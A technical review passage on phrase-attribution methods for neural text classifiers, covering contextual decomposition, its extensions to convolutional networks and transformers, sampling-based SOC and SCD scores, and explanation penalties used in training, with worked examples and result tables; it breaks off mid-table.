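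Du and colleagues tested REAT on SST and Yelp with an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional GRU. In one test, they took 142 SST texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With the LSTM, the average drop was 0.318 for REAT and 0.253 for integrated gradients, the best of the established methods. The drop was only 0.207 for a version of REAT without forgetting, so the correction for forgetting matters. With the two GRUs, REAT's lead over gradient times input was small (0.311 against 0.301, and 0.196 against 0.178). Du and colleagues cite CD as one of the two methods most similar to theirs, but did not include it in the comparison.

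They also showed how such scores can help find errors. Their LSTM was 99.97% confident that a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT attributed the largest share of that prediction to "terribly". Replacing the word confirmed this independently of REAT. With "extremely", the network switched to positive with 81% confidence, and with "very" its confidence reached 99.5%.

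### What the choice of rule changes

The three methods differ mainly in how they handle the effect of earlier words on the current one. In the single-coordinate example, the network added −0.381 to the cell when it processed "good" after "not".

| Method | Credit to "good" | Treatment of the products that join "good" and "not" |
|---|---|---|
| CD | +0.352 | all go to the rest |
| Generalised CD, main setting | +0.241 | "good" gets those in which "not" acts only on the gate |
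| REAT | −0.381 | all go to "good", the current word |

REAT's figure leaves out the final tanh and the output gate, which would shrink it without changing its sign. In the example, generalised CD gives "good" its own share of the candidate, 0.482, multiplied by the input gate's actual value, 0.5.

The methods also differ when a later word makes the network forget the phrase. In the forget-gate example, CD kept 0.7 of the phrase's content, whereas generalised CD and REAT would both keep 0.1, the fraction that the network itself kept.

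CD is better for checking whether the network treats "very good" as praise even though the review is negative. Because it keeps interactions out of the scores of the parts, it can also measure negation by subtracting those scores from the score of the whole phrase. REAT is quicker for tracing how the network arrived at its output word by word, and its scores are additive, but a negative score for "good" may only mean that "not" came before it. Generalised CD suits questions about a particular mechanism, such as whether a prediction comes from the subject or from the biases, where the analyst can compare several settings on the same sentences.

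## Extending contextual decomposition to convolutional networks and transformers

The CD rules for LSTMs divide gates that other kinds of network don't have. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, therefore rewrote CD as a list of rules, one for each type of layer. An analyst can chain these rules to decompose any network built from those layers. Singh and colleagues needed the resulting scores for their main contribution, a procedure for choosing which phrases to show.

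CD starts by splitting the input. The first β holds the embeddings of the phrase, with zeros at every other position, and the first γ holds the embeddings of the other words, with zeros in place of the phrase. Each layer g_i takes such a pair and returns a new pair that adds up to the layer's true output:

$$\beta_i + \gamma_i = g_i(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1})$$

As with LSTMs, the last β gives the phrase's score for each class, and each phrase needs its own pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network normally.

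### Rules for convolutional networks

A convolutional network for text slides small filters along the sentence. At each position, a filter multiplies the embeddings of a few neighbouring words by fixed weights and adds a bias. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and max-pooling keeps the largest result.

Linear and convolutional layers apply their weights W to β and γ separately. This gives a contribution p = Wβ_{i−1} from the phrase and a contribution r = Wγ_{i−1} from the rest, and leaves only the bias b to divide. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute size of the two contributions:

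$$\beta_i = p + \frac{|p|}{|p| + |r|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = r + \frac{|r|}{|p| + |r|}\, b$$

The formula applies to each output of the layer separately. If the phrase contributes 3, the other words −1 and the bias 1, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias. The result is 3.75 for the phrase and −0.75 for the rest, which add up to the true output of 3. Code must also handle the case where both contributions are zero, because the fraction is then undefined.

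For max-pooling, CD takes β and γ from the position that had the highest activation when the network processed the whole text. Suppose a filter returns 1 at "very good" (2 from the phrase and −1 from a neighbouring word) and 1.5 somewhere else. Pooling keeps the 1.5, so this filter adds nothing to the score for "very good".

Dropout, which switches off random values during training and rescales the others, acts on β and γ in the same way. The ReLU rule computes the phrase's part first and gives the remainder to γ:

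$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

Singh and colleagues had first tried extending the LSTM rules directly. They kept the bias out of the phrase's part and averaged each ReLU over the orders in which its terms could be added, as CD does with tanh. This performed badly on deep networks that classify photographs. Dividing the bias between the two parts made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped the scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not affect the decision. They judged both changes by eye on a handful of images.

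They add that the changes had little effect on their smaller networks for SST and handwritten digits. The SST network was an LSTM with no convolutions or ReLUs, so it could hardly have shown a difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show which rules are better for a convolutional text classifier.

### Phrases that only suppress

The choice of ReLU rule can determine whether a phrase gets a score at all. The table applies both rules to a single ReLU. The averaging rule uses the LSTM formula for tanh but replaces tanh with ReLU.

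| Input from phrase (β) | Input from rest (γ) | True output | Phrase's share, Singh and colleagues | Phrase's share, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the ReLU returns 2 with the phrase and would return 3 without it. The averaging rule records half of this reduction, while the rule of Singh and colleagues records none. Under their rule, a phrase that only suppresses units in this way has a β of zero after the first ReLU and in all later layers. Negative scores are still possible, because a unit that responds to "not" can have a negative weight in the positive logit, but the rule misses a "not" that works only by suppressing the units that respond to "good".

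This happens because the rule computes the phrase's part without using γ. In a network without biases or max-pooling, the CD score would equal the direct-feed score, which is the network's output when zero vectors replace the words outside the phrase. Those other words affect the CD score only through how the biases are divided and which positions win the max-pooling. Singh and colleagues compare CD with direct feed, which they call "build-up", on one image and find the two similar in early layers and different in later ones. Anyone who uses these rules on a convolutional text classifier should also compute direct feed, because CD has added little if the two sets of scores nearly coincide.

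However, the rule of Singh and colleagues is better for measuring negation by subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's score. Suppose a text consists only of "not" and "good", which contribute −1 and 3 to a ReLU. Their rule scores "not" at 0, "good" at 3 and "not good" at 2, so the interaction is −1. The averaging rule gives −0.5, 2.5 and 2, and the interaction is zero because averaging has already divided it between the two words. The averaging rule is therefore better for testing whether "not" lowers the unit's output, and the other rule for testing whether "not" and "good" interact.

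### A version for characters

In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) developed a convolutional version of CD at the same time and kept the averaging rule. Their networks read a single Finnish, Spanish or Swedish word letter by letter and predict grammatical features such as number and gender, so the groups they score are sets of characters. They average each ReLU over all orders of three terms (the chosen characters, the other characters and the bias) and add the bias's share to γ. They use the same max-pooling rule as Singh and colleagues. For the Spanish adjective "económicas", the letter "a" gets the highest score for feminine and "s" the highest for plural, consistent with Spanish grammar.

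They also tested the method on a task with a known answer. They added an artificial character before singular Spanish words with probability p and before plural words with probability 1 − p. At p = 1, where the character alone identifies the class, the network classified every singular word correctly, and the character always had the highest CD score. As p fell to 0.5, where the character carries no information, its score became less important than those of the real letters. This is evidence that the method finds a cue that is sufficient on its own. The experiment does not test suppression or interactions, where the ReLU rules differ.

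### What transformers add

Attention multiplies queries by keys to get the match scores, then multiplies the attention weights by the values. Either product can combine a factor from the phrase with a factor from another word, so applying CD requires the same choice as it does for the gates of an LSTM.

Between the two multiplications, a softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. A word outside the phrase can therefore reduce the attention on "very good" by matching the query better. The softmax is also awkward to split because it returns equal weights, rather than zeros, when all its inputs are zero.

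Layer normalisation is a further complication because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole of a token's vector. It first subtracts the vector's mean, and after dividing it applies a learned scale and offset. For example, the vector (4, 2) has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1) before the scale and offset. If the phrase contributed only (0.01, 0) to that vector, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole vector gives the phrase (0.005, −0.005) and the rest (0.995, −0.995). Normalising the phrase's part by itself would give (1, −1), which is the entire output. An implementation should therefore use the standard deviation of the whole vector and treat it as a constant, even though this ignores the phrase's own effect on it.

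### The two versions of CD-T

Jin and colleagues scored phrases in BERT with a form of CD in 2019. The method now known as contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) appeared in July 2024 in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, where Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used it to score both input phrases and attention heads. They later changed the paper's title, attention rules and experiments, and the final version dates from March 2025. Anyone citing or implementing CD-T should specify the version.

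The first version keeps the network's actual attention weights and splits only the values. If α_ij is the weight that token i places on token j, the phrase's part of the output at token i is

$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \beta^v_j$$

where β^v_j is the phrase's part of token j's value. Each product goes to whoever supplied the value, much as generalised CD's main setting assigns gated content in an LSTM. If "not" works by changing how much attention "good" receives, the change therefore appears in the score of "good". Hsu and colleagues mention that they could have split the weights too, but found the simpler rule easier to implement and reliable enough. For functions such as ReLU they use the averaging rule.

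The final version, by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, splits queries, keys and values, and divides their biases in proportion, as Singh and colleagues do. It gives the phrase only what follows from its own parts:

$$\beta_{\text{match}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{match}}), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}$$

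Here d_k is the length of the key vectors. At each step, γ is the true result minus β.

In BERT's first layer, this usually means that the credit a phrase gets through the marker token doesn't depend on the real attention weights. The logits come from the marker, which is usually outside the phrase, so the phrase's part of the marker's query is zero. The match scores in β are then all zero, and the softmax turns them into equal weights. Suppose that a text has ten tokens, the marker places a weight of 0.6 on "good", and one coordinate of the value of "good" is 2. The first version credits "good" with 1.2. The final version credits it with 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and puts the other 1.0 in γ. With forty tokens the credit would be 0.05, even if the real attention weight were still 0.6. The marker picks up some of the phrase's content in this layer, so the phrase's part of its query is generally no longer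 zero in later layers.

Anyone who scores phrases with the final version has to check how the code handles layer normalisation, because the paper gives no equation for it. Hsu and colleagues also found that the numbers could become unstable over many layers, especially where β and γ have opposite signs. When the signs differ, they set one of the two to zero and give the other the sum. For example, β = −1 and γ = 3 would become 0 and 2 (or 2 and 0), which removes the conflict between phrase and context. This makes the shortcut risky for phrase scores, because negation consists of such conflicts.

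### What CD-T has shown so far

The evidence for CD-T as a phrase-scoring method comes from the first version. Hsu and colleagues ran it on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and for AGNews, a dataset of news articles on four topics. The highest-scoring phrases they list fit their labels, such as "a beautiful madness" for positive and "the movie fails" for negative. A list of extreme cases is a weak test, though, because any method that roughly tracks sentiment should pass it.

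They also asked eleven graduate students to tell an accurate classifier from a damaged copy by looking at explanations. Shuffling 5% or 10% of the weights had cut the copy's accuracy from 92.4% to 60.9% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 66.7% on AGNews. With LIME or SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values), the students did no better than chance. With CD-T, they did about as well as with integrated gradients on SST-2 and worse on AGNews. Eleven people are too few to rank methods that score so closely.

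The final version drops the phrase experiments and scores only attention heads. Hsu and colleagues use these scores to find circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular task. They split a head's output into its average over reference examples (γ) and the deviation from that average (β). They then pass both parts through the rest of the network, keep the heads with the largest effect, and repeat the search from those heads.

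One of the three tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Researchers had already found circuits for these tasks by hand. CD-T's ranking of the heads agreed well with those circuits. The average area under the ROC curve was 97%, where 100% would mean that every head in the manual circuit ranks above every other head. CD-T took seconds, whereas ACDC, an established automated method, often took hours. These are good results for circuit discovery, but they are little evidence of whether CD-T scores "very good" correctly, because the experiments never split the input by words.

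Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, apply CD-T to sentiment classification in Indonesian and four regional languages, using small Llama models. They too score heads, but change the method in two ways. They calculate each head's average from the same number of examples in each class, because ordinary reviews have no obvious counterpart to a sentence with the names swapped. They also replace the original unsigned measure of relevance with the head's contribution to the correct label minus its average contribution to the other labels.

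In the model with one billion parameters, Nur'aini and colleagues selected about 63 of the 512 attention heads. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads from outside the selection. The selected heads are the only attention heads they update when adapting the model to a new language. The signed measure would also suit phrases, because a phrase score has to show which class the phrase favours.

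### Penalising CD scores during training

CD scores can also serve to change a network. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

The sums run over the training examples i and the groups of features S that the user wants to control. The target e is the score the user considers right, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rieger and colleagues pass the CD scores through a softmax before comparing them with the target. With two classes, a group that contributes nothing then gets 0.5 for each class.

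CD suits training with a penalty on attribution scores because its scores come from a forward pass made of ordinary network operations, so backpropagation can differentiate them like any other output. A penalty on gradient-based scores requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more computation and more than doubles the memory. CD also makes it possible to freeze the early layers and train only the last few.

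To test the method on text, Rieger and colleagues planted misleading cues in the SST training reviews. In one version, every positive review contained the word "text" and every negative one the word "video". In the others, the label determined the choice between "the" and "a", or between "he" and "she". They trained an LSTM on each version, with and without a penalty on the cues, and tested it on reviews without the planted pattern.

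| Planted cue | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns. The gains are large, but they do not fully restore accuracy. Singh and colleagues reached 86.2% on normal SST data with an LSTM from the same public code.

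One reason may be that the penalty applies only to β. In an LSTM, CD assigns most products of the cue and other words to γ, so a network can reduce the penalised score while still using the cue in combination with its neighbours. A low CD score after such training is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the cue. Accuracy on data without the cue is a better check.

Deleting "text" and "video" from the training reviews would have been simpler than using CDEP. CDEP is more interesting when the user wants to discourage the model from relying on single features but still let it use combinations of them. In a second experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training set and inverted the colours in the test set. Penalising the scores of individual pixels, which carry only colour, raised test accuracy from almost zero to 31%. Two gradient-based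 penalties did no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

### Available code

The acd package, which accompanies the conference version of the paper by Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019), computes CD scores for networks written in PyTorch. It includes example notebooks for sentiment models and images, along with simple implementations of integrated gradients and gradient times input. According to its documentation, it often works without changes on networks built from common layers, such as the image networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Networks with custom layers, or with layers missing from PyTorch's list of modules, may need a hand-written function. Transformer code often computes attention products directly in the forward pass, so they don't appear in that list, and the package is unlikely to handle BERT without additional code. Godin and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues, and Rieger and colleagues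 have each released code for their own versions.

Before trusting any of these programs on a new network, one should check that β and γ add up to the real logits. This catches coding errors but can miss a bad rule, because most of the rules define γ as the remainder after subtracting β. Two further checks are that an empty phrase scores zero and that the whole text, including any marker tokens, receives the full logits. The whole-text check does not apply to the version by Godin and colleagues, which always leaves the biases in γ.

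## Scoring a phrase independently of the words around it

CD's score for a phrase still depends on the rest of the sentence, although CD is meant to isolate what the phrase contributes by itself. Jin and colleagues object that a score for "very good" alone should stay the same when the neighbouring words change. They call this property context independence.

A single tanh unit shows that CD lacks it. Suppose the phrase always contributes 1 to the unit's input and the bias is zero.

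| Input from the other words | Phrase's share under CD |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.482 |
| 0 | 0.762 |
| +2 | 0.396 |

Singh and colleagues' rules for convolutional networks also depend on the context, because they divide each bias between the phrase and the other words according to the size of their contributions. In the earlier example, a phrase that contributed 3 ended up with 3.75. If the other words contributed −3 instead of −1, the phrase would get half the bias of 1 and end up with 3.5.

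Scoring a phrase independently of the words around it matters most for measuring interactions. Subtracting the scores of two parts from the score of the whole only works if neither part's score already includes the effect of the other. In the earlier tanh example, where "good" contributes 1 and "not" contributes −2, CD's shares add up to the unit's output of −0.762, so there seems to be no interaction. Separately, the two words would produce tanh(1) = 0.762 and tanh(−2) = −0.964, which sum to −0.202, so the interaction is −0.762 − (−0.202) = −0.56. For a text of just these two words, CD's negation score misses this part of the interaction and includes only the part that arises where gates multiply content.

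### Averaging over possible contexts

Jin and colleagues propose removing the phrase in many different contexts and averaging the effect. Their *N-context independent importance* varies the N words next to the phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence alone:

$$\phi_N(p) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,s(p, w, r) - s(\varnothing, w, r)\,\big]$$

Here p is the phrase, w the neighbouring words, r the rest of the sentence, s the classifier's output, and ∅ a mask in place of the phrase. The average is taken over neighbours likely to occur given p and r. If N covers the whole sentence, the phrase has the same score wherever it occurs. With a smaller N, distant words can still influence the score.

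In "not very good", let the window be the one word before "very good". Suppose "not" has probability q in that position, and every other likely word leaves the output unchanged. The phrase adds −1.5 after "not" and 3 otherwise, so

$$\phi = 3(1-q) - 1.5q = 3 - 4.5q$$

With q = 0.1, the score is 2.55. Setting q to 0 gives the direct-feed score, 1 gives the occlusion score, and ½ gives 0.75, the Shapley value of the phrase treated as one player. Like the Shapley value, the new score averages the direct-feed and occlusion scores, but it weights them by how often each context is likely to occur.

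The most direct estimate would average over the training sentences that contain the phrase. This works for single words, but most long phrases occur in no other sentence, so the estimate approaches ordinary occlusion. Jin and colleagues therefore sample the neighbouring words from a language model. They train two LSTMs, one in each direction, on the classifier's training texts, and mention a masked language model as an alternative.

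### Sampling and occlusion

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) follows the definition directly. For each phrase, the steps are:

1. Blank out the N neighbouring words.
2. Draw K sets of replacements from the language model, given the phrase and the remaining words.
3. Run the classifier on each new text, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
4. Average the K differences.

SOC uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture. Jin and colleagues chose N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between speed and quality. With these settings, each phrase takes 40 classifier runs, which can be batched, plus the work of generating 20 sets of neighbours. For a 40-word review, scoring the 79 words and phrases in a binary parse tree takes 3,160 runs, and scoring all 820 spans takes 32,800, compared with 820 passes for CD.

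Averaging 20 samples also leaves some noise. In the example with q = 0.1, the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.35, so their average has a standard error of 0.3, which can easily hide a small interaction. The instructions for INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the code released with the method, show sample scores of 0.829 for "best", 0.095 for "film" and 0.806 for "best film". Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives an interaction of −0.12, which one shouldn't interpret without repeating the sampling.

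Padding tokens are unnatural input, especially when they replace a long phrase. Jin and colleagues suggest sampling a substitute for the phrase as well, but found no evidence that it improved the results. For longer texts, they suggest replacing the occlusion step with a Shapley calculation. If a review praises the film again outside the window, removing the phrase may change little in any of the sampled contexts, so SOC has the same problem with repetition as occlusion.

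### Sampling and contextual decomposition

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's split into β and γ, but changes how it divides activation functions. It first runs the network on K sampled texts and records the input h_k of every unit. It then decomposes the original sentence, and at each unit the phrase's share is

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\big]$$

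where σ now stands for any activation function. Suppose again that the phrase contributes 1 to a tanh unit, and that the other words contribute −2, 0 and +2 in three sampled texts. The inputs are then −1, 1 and 3, and the differences are 0.202, 0.762 and 0.031. The phrase's share is their average, 0.332, whatever the actual sentence contributes.

Unlike this formula, INK Lab's released LSTM code counts the actual sentence as one more context and divides by K + 1. The share in the example would then be 0.299 if the actual context contributes −2 and 0.257 if it contributes +2. With K = 20, the actual sentence has a weight of 1/21, so the score still depends somewhat on context, but much less than in CD.

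When an LSTM multiplies two quantities, SCD also averages over contexts. In the earlier forget-gate example, CD left the phrase with 0.7 of its content. If the gate averages 0.6 over the sampled texts, SCD leaves the phrase with 0.6. In transformers, Jin and colleagues do not split the softmax. For short phrases, they also ignore the phrase's effect on the divisor in layer normalisation, which improved their results.

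With K = 20, SCD takes 20 ordinary runs to record the activations, plus one decomposition pass. That is about half as many passes as SOC needs, but the decomposition pass is slower than an ordinary run because it averages over 20 values at every unit. SCD also needs access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer.

### Results on SST-2 and Yelp

To compare the methods on SST-2, Jin and colleagues scored every phrase in the parse trees and calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and the human labels. Their BERT classifier was 92% accurate and their LSTM 82%. Yelp has no phrase labels, so they instead compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model, using 500 texts of at most 40 words.

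| Method | SST-2 phrases, BERT | SST-2 phrases, LSTM | Yelp words, BERT | Yelp words, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Direct feed | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Average over training sentences | 0.474 | 0.496 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
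| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

The row labelled ACD uses the CD rules of Singh and colleagues, which belong to a procedure called agglomerative contextual decomposition.

On BERT, SOC clearly has the highest correlation, and sampling the neighbouring words raises occlusion's correlation from 0.408 to 0.663. SCD only matches GradSHAP, which adds up word scores, so a correlation of about 0.60 does not show that a method captures how words combine. CD's low score on BERT may partly reflect how Jin and colleagues adapted it to transformers, since there were no standard rules for doing so at the time.

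The LSTM results give little reason to prefer the new methods. Direct feed nearly matches SOC and needs one run per phrase instead of 40. ACD's very low figure may come from its activation rule, which gives the phrase σ(β). A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so applying this rule literally to an LSTM's gates would credit a phrase with 0.5 even where its contribution β is zero.

The Yelp results contradict Jin and colleagues' claim that their algorithms consistently outperform the competitors. Direct feed beats both of their algorithms on the LSTM, and averaging over training sentences gives the best result on both networks. The Yelp test also favours averaging, because a linear coefficient is itself a summary of a word's role across many texts.

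To test whether averaging alone could explain SOC's lead on BERT, Jin and colleagues averaged each method's scores for the same word or phrase over all 2,210 SST-2 test sentences. Occlusion's phrase correlation rose only to 0.437 and CD's to 0.376, while SOC's reached 0.671. This doesn't fully settle the question, because a long phrase usually occurs only once and so has just one score.

When they replaced the neighbours with padding instead of sampling them, the correlations were much lower. Increasing K helped, while widening the window helped at first and then made little difference. SCD and SOC also did well on TACRED and in a study that asked people which explanations made them trust the model.

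### Whether a score should ignore its sentence

Context-independent scores are useful for comparing phrases across texts. Jin and colleagues use them to extract patterns that a classifier has learned, such as "frighteningly evocative" for positive reviews and "neither funny nor provocative" for negative ones. The scores are less useful for explaining one prediction. Explaining why the classifier labelled "not very good" as negative requires knowing that "very good" lowers the output by 1.5 in this sentence, whereas its SOC score of 2.55 describes the phrase's usual effect.

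Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats explaining a single prediction as a global problem, one about the model's average behaviour. They argue that a hierarchy of phrases restores the missing information, because the reader sees a positive score for "very good" and a negative one for the longer phrase with "not". This is a good answer if the reader sees both scores, but the SOC score for "very good" would be misleading on its own.

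The average also depends on the language model. Reviewers mostly write "all that good" after "not". If q is 0.9 for this phrase and the classifier treats it exactly like "very good", its SOC score is 3 − 4.05 = −1.05. The score is negative because the phrase usually follows "not", even though the classifier would score the phrase as positive by itself. Language models trained on different texts can give different scores for the same classifier, so anyone who reports SOC scores should also report the language model's training data.

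Averaging also doesn't fully remove interactions from the scores of the parts. Suppose that half of the sampled continuations after "not" are as positive as "very good" and the others are neutral. "Not" changes the output by −5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so its SOC score is −2.75. With 2.55 for "very good" and −2 for the whole text, the interaction is −1.8, compared with −4.5 when calculated from the classifier's outputs for the words alone. The interaction is smaller because the SOC score of "not" already includes much of its usual effect on praise.

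Jin and colleagues want a phrase's score to be context-independent and non-additive, where non-additive means that the score need not be the sum of the phrase's word scores. Direct feed has both properties, and it is fully context-independent even where SOC with a limited window is not. Context independence alone is therefore no reason to prefer SOC, and the argument for it has to be that direct feed relies on unnatural fragments.

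Jin and colleagues support this with an LSTM that they also trained on isolated words with reversed labels. It classified whole sentences as accurately as before, but direct feed's correlations fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while those of SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. Direct feed correctly measured how the network treats isolated words, but this no longer indicated how it treats the same words in a sentence. Few real classifiers will have been trained this way, so direct feed remains the sensible first choice for an ordinary LSTM. For BERT, SOC better measures a phrase's usual effect, and occlusion can be added to show its effect in a particular sentence.

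### Reducing a classifier's reliance on group names

Context-independent scores are useful for finding words that a classifier reacts to wherever they appear. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT to detect hate speech using 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Of these posts, 2,027 were hateful. The 20 words with the highest average SOC scores for "hate" included "jews", "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality", alongside slurs.

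To measure the consequences, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that mention any of 25 group names, and assumed that none of them was hate speech. The classifier labelled 22% of the articles as hateful. Kennedy and colleagues then added a penalty on the SOC scores of the group names to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

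S is the set of names, x is the post, and α is the strength of the penalty. With both the window and the number of samples reduced to 5 during training to save time, an epoch took almost 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for ordinary training.

They compared this with deleting the names from all texts and with a penalty on plain occlusion scores. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments. The table gives accuracy on the news articles and the F1 score on Gab, both as percentages. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags).

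| Training | Gab F1, original | News accuracy, original | Gab F1, replication | News accuracy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

With α = 1, the SOC penalty avoids as many false alarms as deleting the names. Its F1 score is about three points higher because its recall is higher (69.4% compared with 60.1%), although its precision is lower (64.3% compared with 67.6%). With α = 0.1, a single trained model may not show the full gain on news articles, because accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about five points.

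Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the SOC penalty preserves recall because it still lets the network use a name in combination with its context. The formula supports this explanation because it squares the average effect over the sampled contexts, so a name can raise the score in hostile contexts and lower it in others with little penalty. The occlusion penalty applies to the name's effect in the actual post, even when the name is part of what makes the post hateful.

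After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the SOC ranking, while "poisoned" rose 357 and "infection" rose 2,556. Kennedy and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the language of hate speech, but that does not easily explain why "stayed" rose 5,606 places. The news articles are better evidence, since SOC was not used to score them.

The benefit is less certain on other data. For classifiers trained on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the penalty with α = 1 raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original study. In the replication, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Purohit and colleagues also tested a set of Twitter posts, where F1 rose from 51.6% to 66.4% with the SOC penalty and to 69.1% with the occlusion penalty. The occlusion penalty needs no language model, and training with it took about two thirds as long as with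 the SOC penalty in the original experiments, so both are worth trying on a new dataset.

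## Scoring phrases when there are more than two classes

Most of the examples so far have used a single output, the positive logit minus the negative logit. A classifier that sorts posts into twenty topics has no such single number, because one phrase can raise several logits at once. The scoring methods still work unchanged, since CD already gives one score per class and the model runs for occlusion, direct feed and SOC produce every logit. The analyst only has to choose how to compare the class scores.

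### Why only differences between classes matter

Adding the same number a to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_j+a}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+a}} = \frac{e^{a}\,e^{z_j}}{e^{a}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_j, \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

A phrase that contributes 1 to every logit has no effect on the prediction, and contributions of (3, 1, −2) have the same effect as (103, 101, 98). Suppose two networks are identical except that one adds 5 to all its logits whenever "good" occurs. They return the same probabilities for every text, but their scores of "good" for any single class can differ by 5.

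Training does little to remove this shared part. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so they don't directly change the average of the logits.

Murdoch and colleagues removed the shared part by displaying the difference between the two classes' CD scores. They noticed that this difference was essentially the same as either score alone, apart from a factor of two, so the two scores must have been nearly equal and opposite, such as +1.5 and −1.5. Training probably causes this. With two classes, the gradient updates to the two rows of output weights are equal and opposite, so the sum of the rows stays at its random starting value. If that value is small, each class's score is roughly the negative of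 the other's.

The shared part is sometimes larger. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of Yelp reviews, joined them ten at a time, and had networks classify these hybrid documents as positive or negative. An explanation method scored a hit if its top word for the predicted class came from a review with that label. On five networks, gradient times input had hit rates of 77% to 88% when computed from the predicted class's logit, and 79% to 95% when computed from its probability. The probability version did better on every network.

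With two classes, this amounts to comparing one logit with the difference between the two. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of that difference multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every word in the text, so the probability and the difference rank the words identically. Using the difference instead of a single logit gained two to four points in the four gated networks and nine points in the convolutional network. Subtracting takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to show a single logit's score for a two-class model.

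### Four ways to compare class scores

With more than two classes, we can subtract class scores in several ways. Let s_c be the phrase's score for class c, k the predicted class, and j another class.

| Comparison | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | s_k | Does the phrase raise the logit of k? |
| Class against the rest | s_k minus the average of all other s_j | Does the phrase favour k over the other classes on average? |
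| Named contrast | s_k − s_j for one chosen j | Does the phrase favour k over j? |
| Strongest-rival margin | s_k minus the largest other s_j | Does the phrase favour k over every other class? |

As an example, take a relation classifier with three classes (siblings, parents and employer) that predicts "siblings". The scores are invented.

| Phrase | Scores (siblings, parents, employer) | Own score | Against the rest | Against parents | Against employer | Strongest-rival margin |
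|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a sister" | (3, 1, −2) | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
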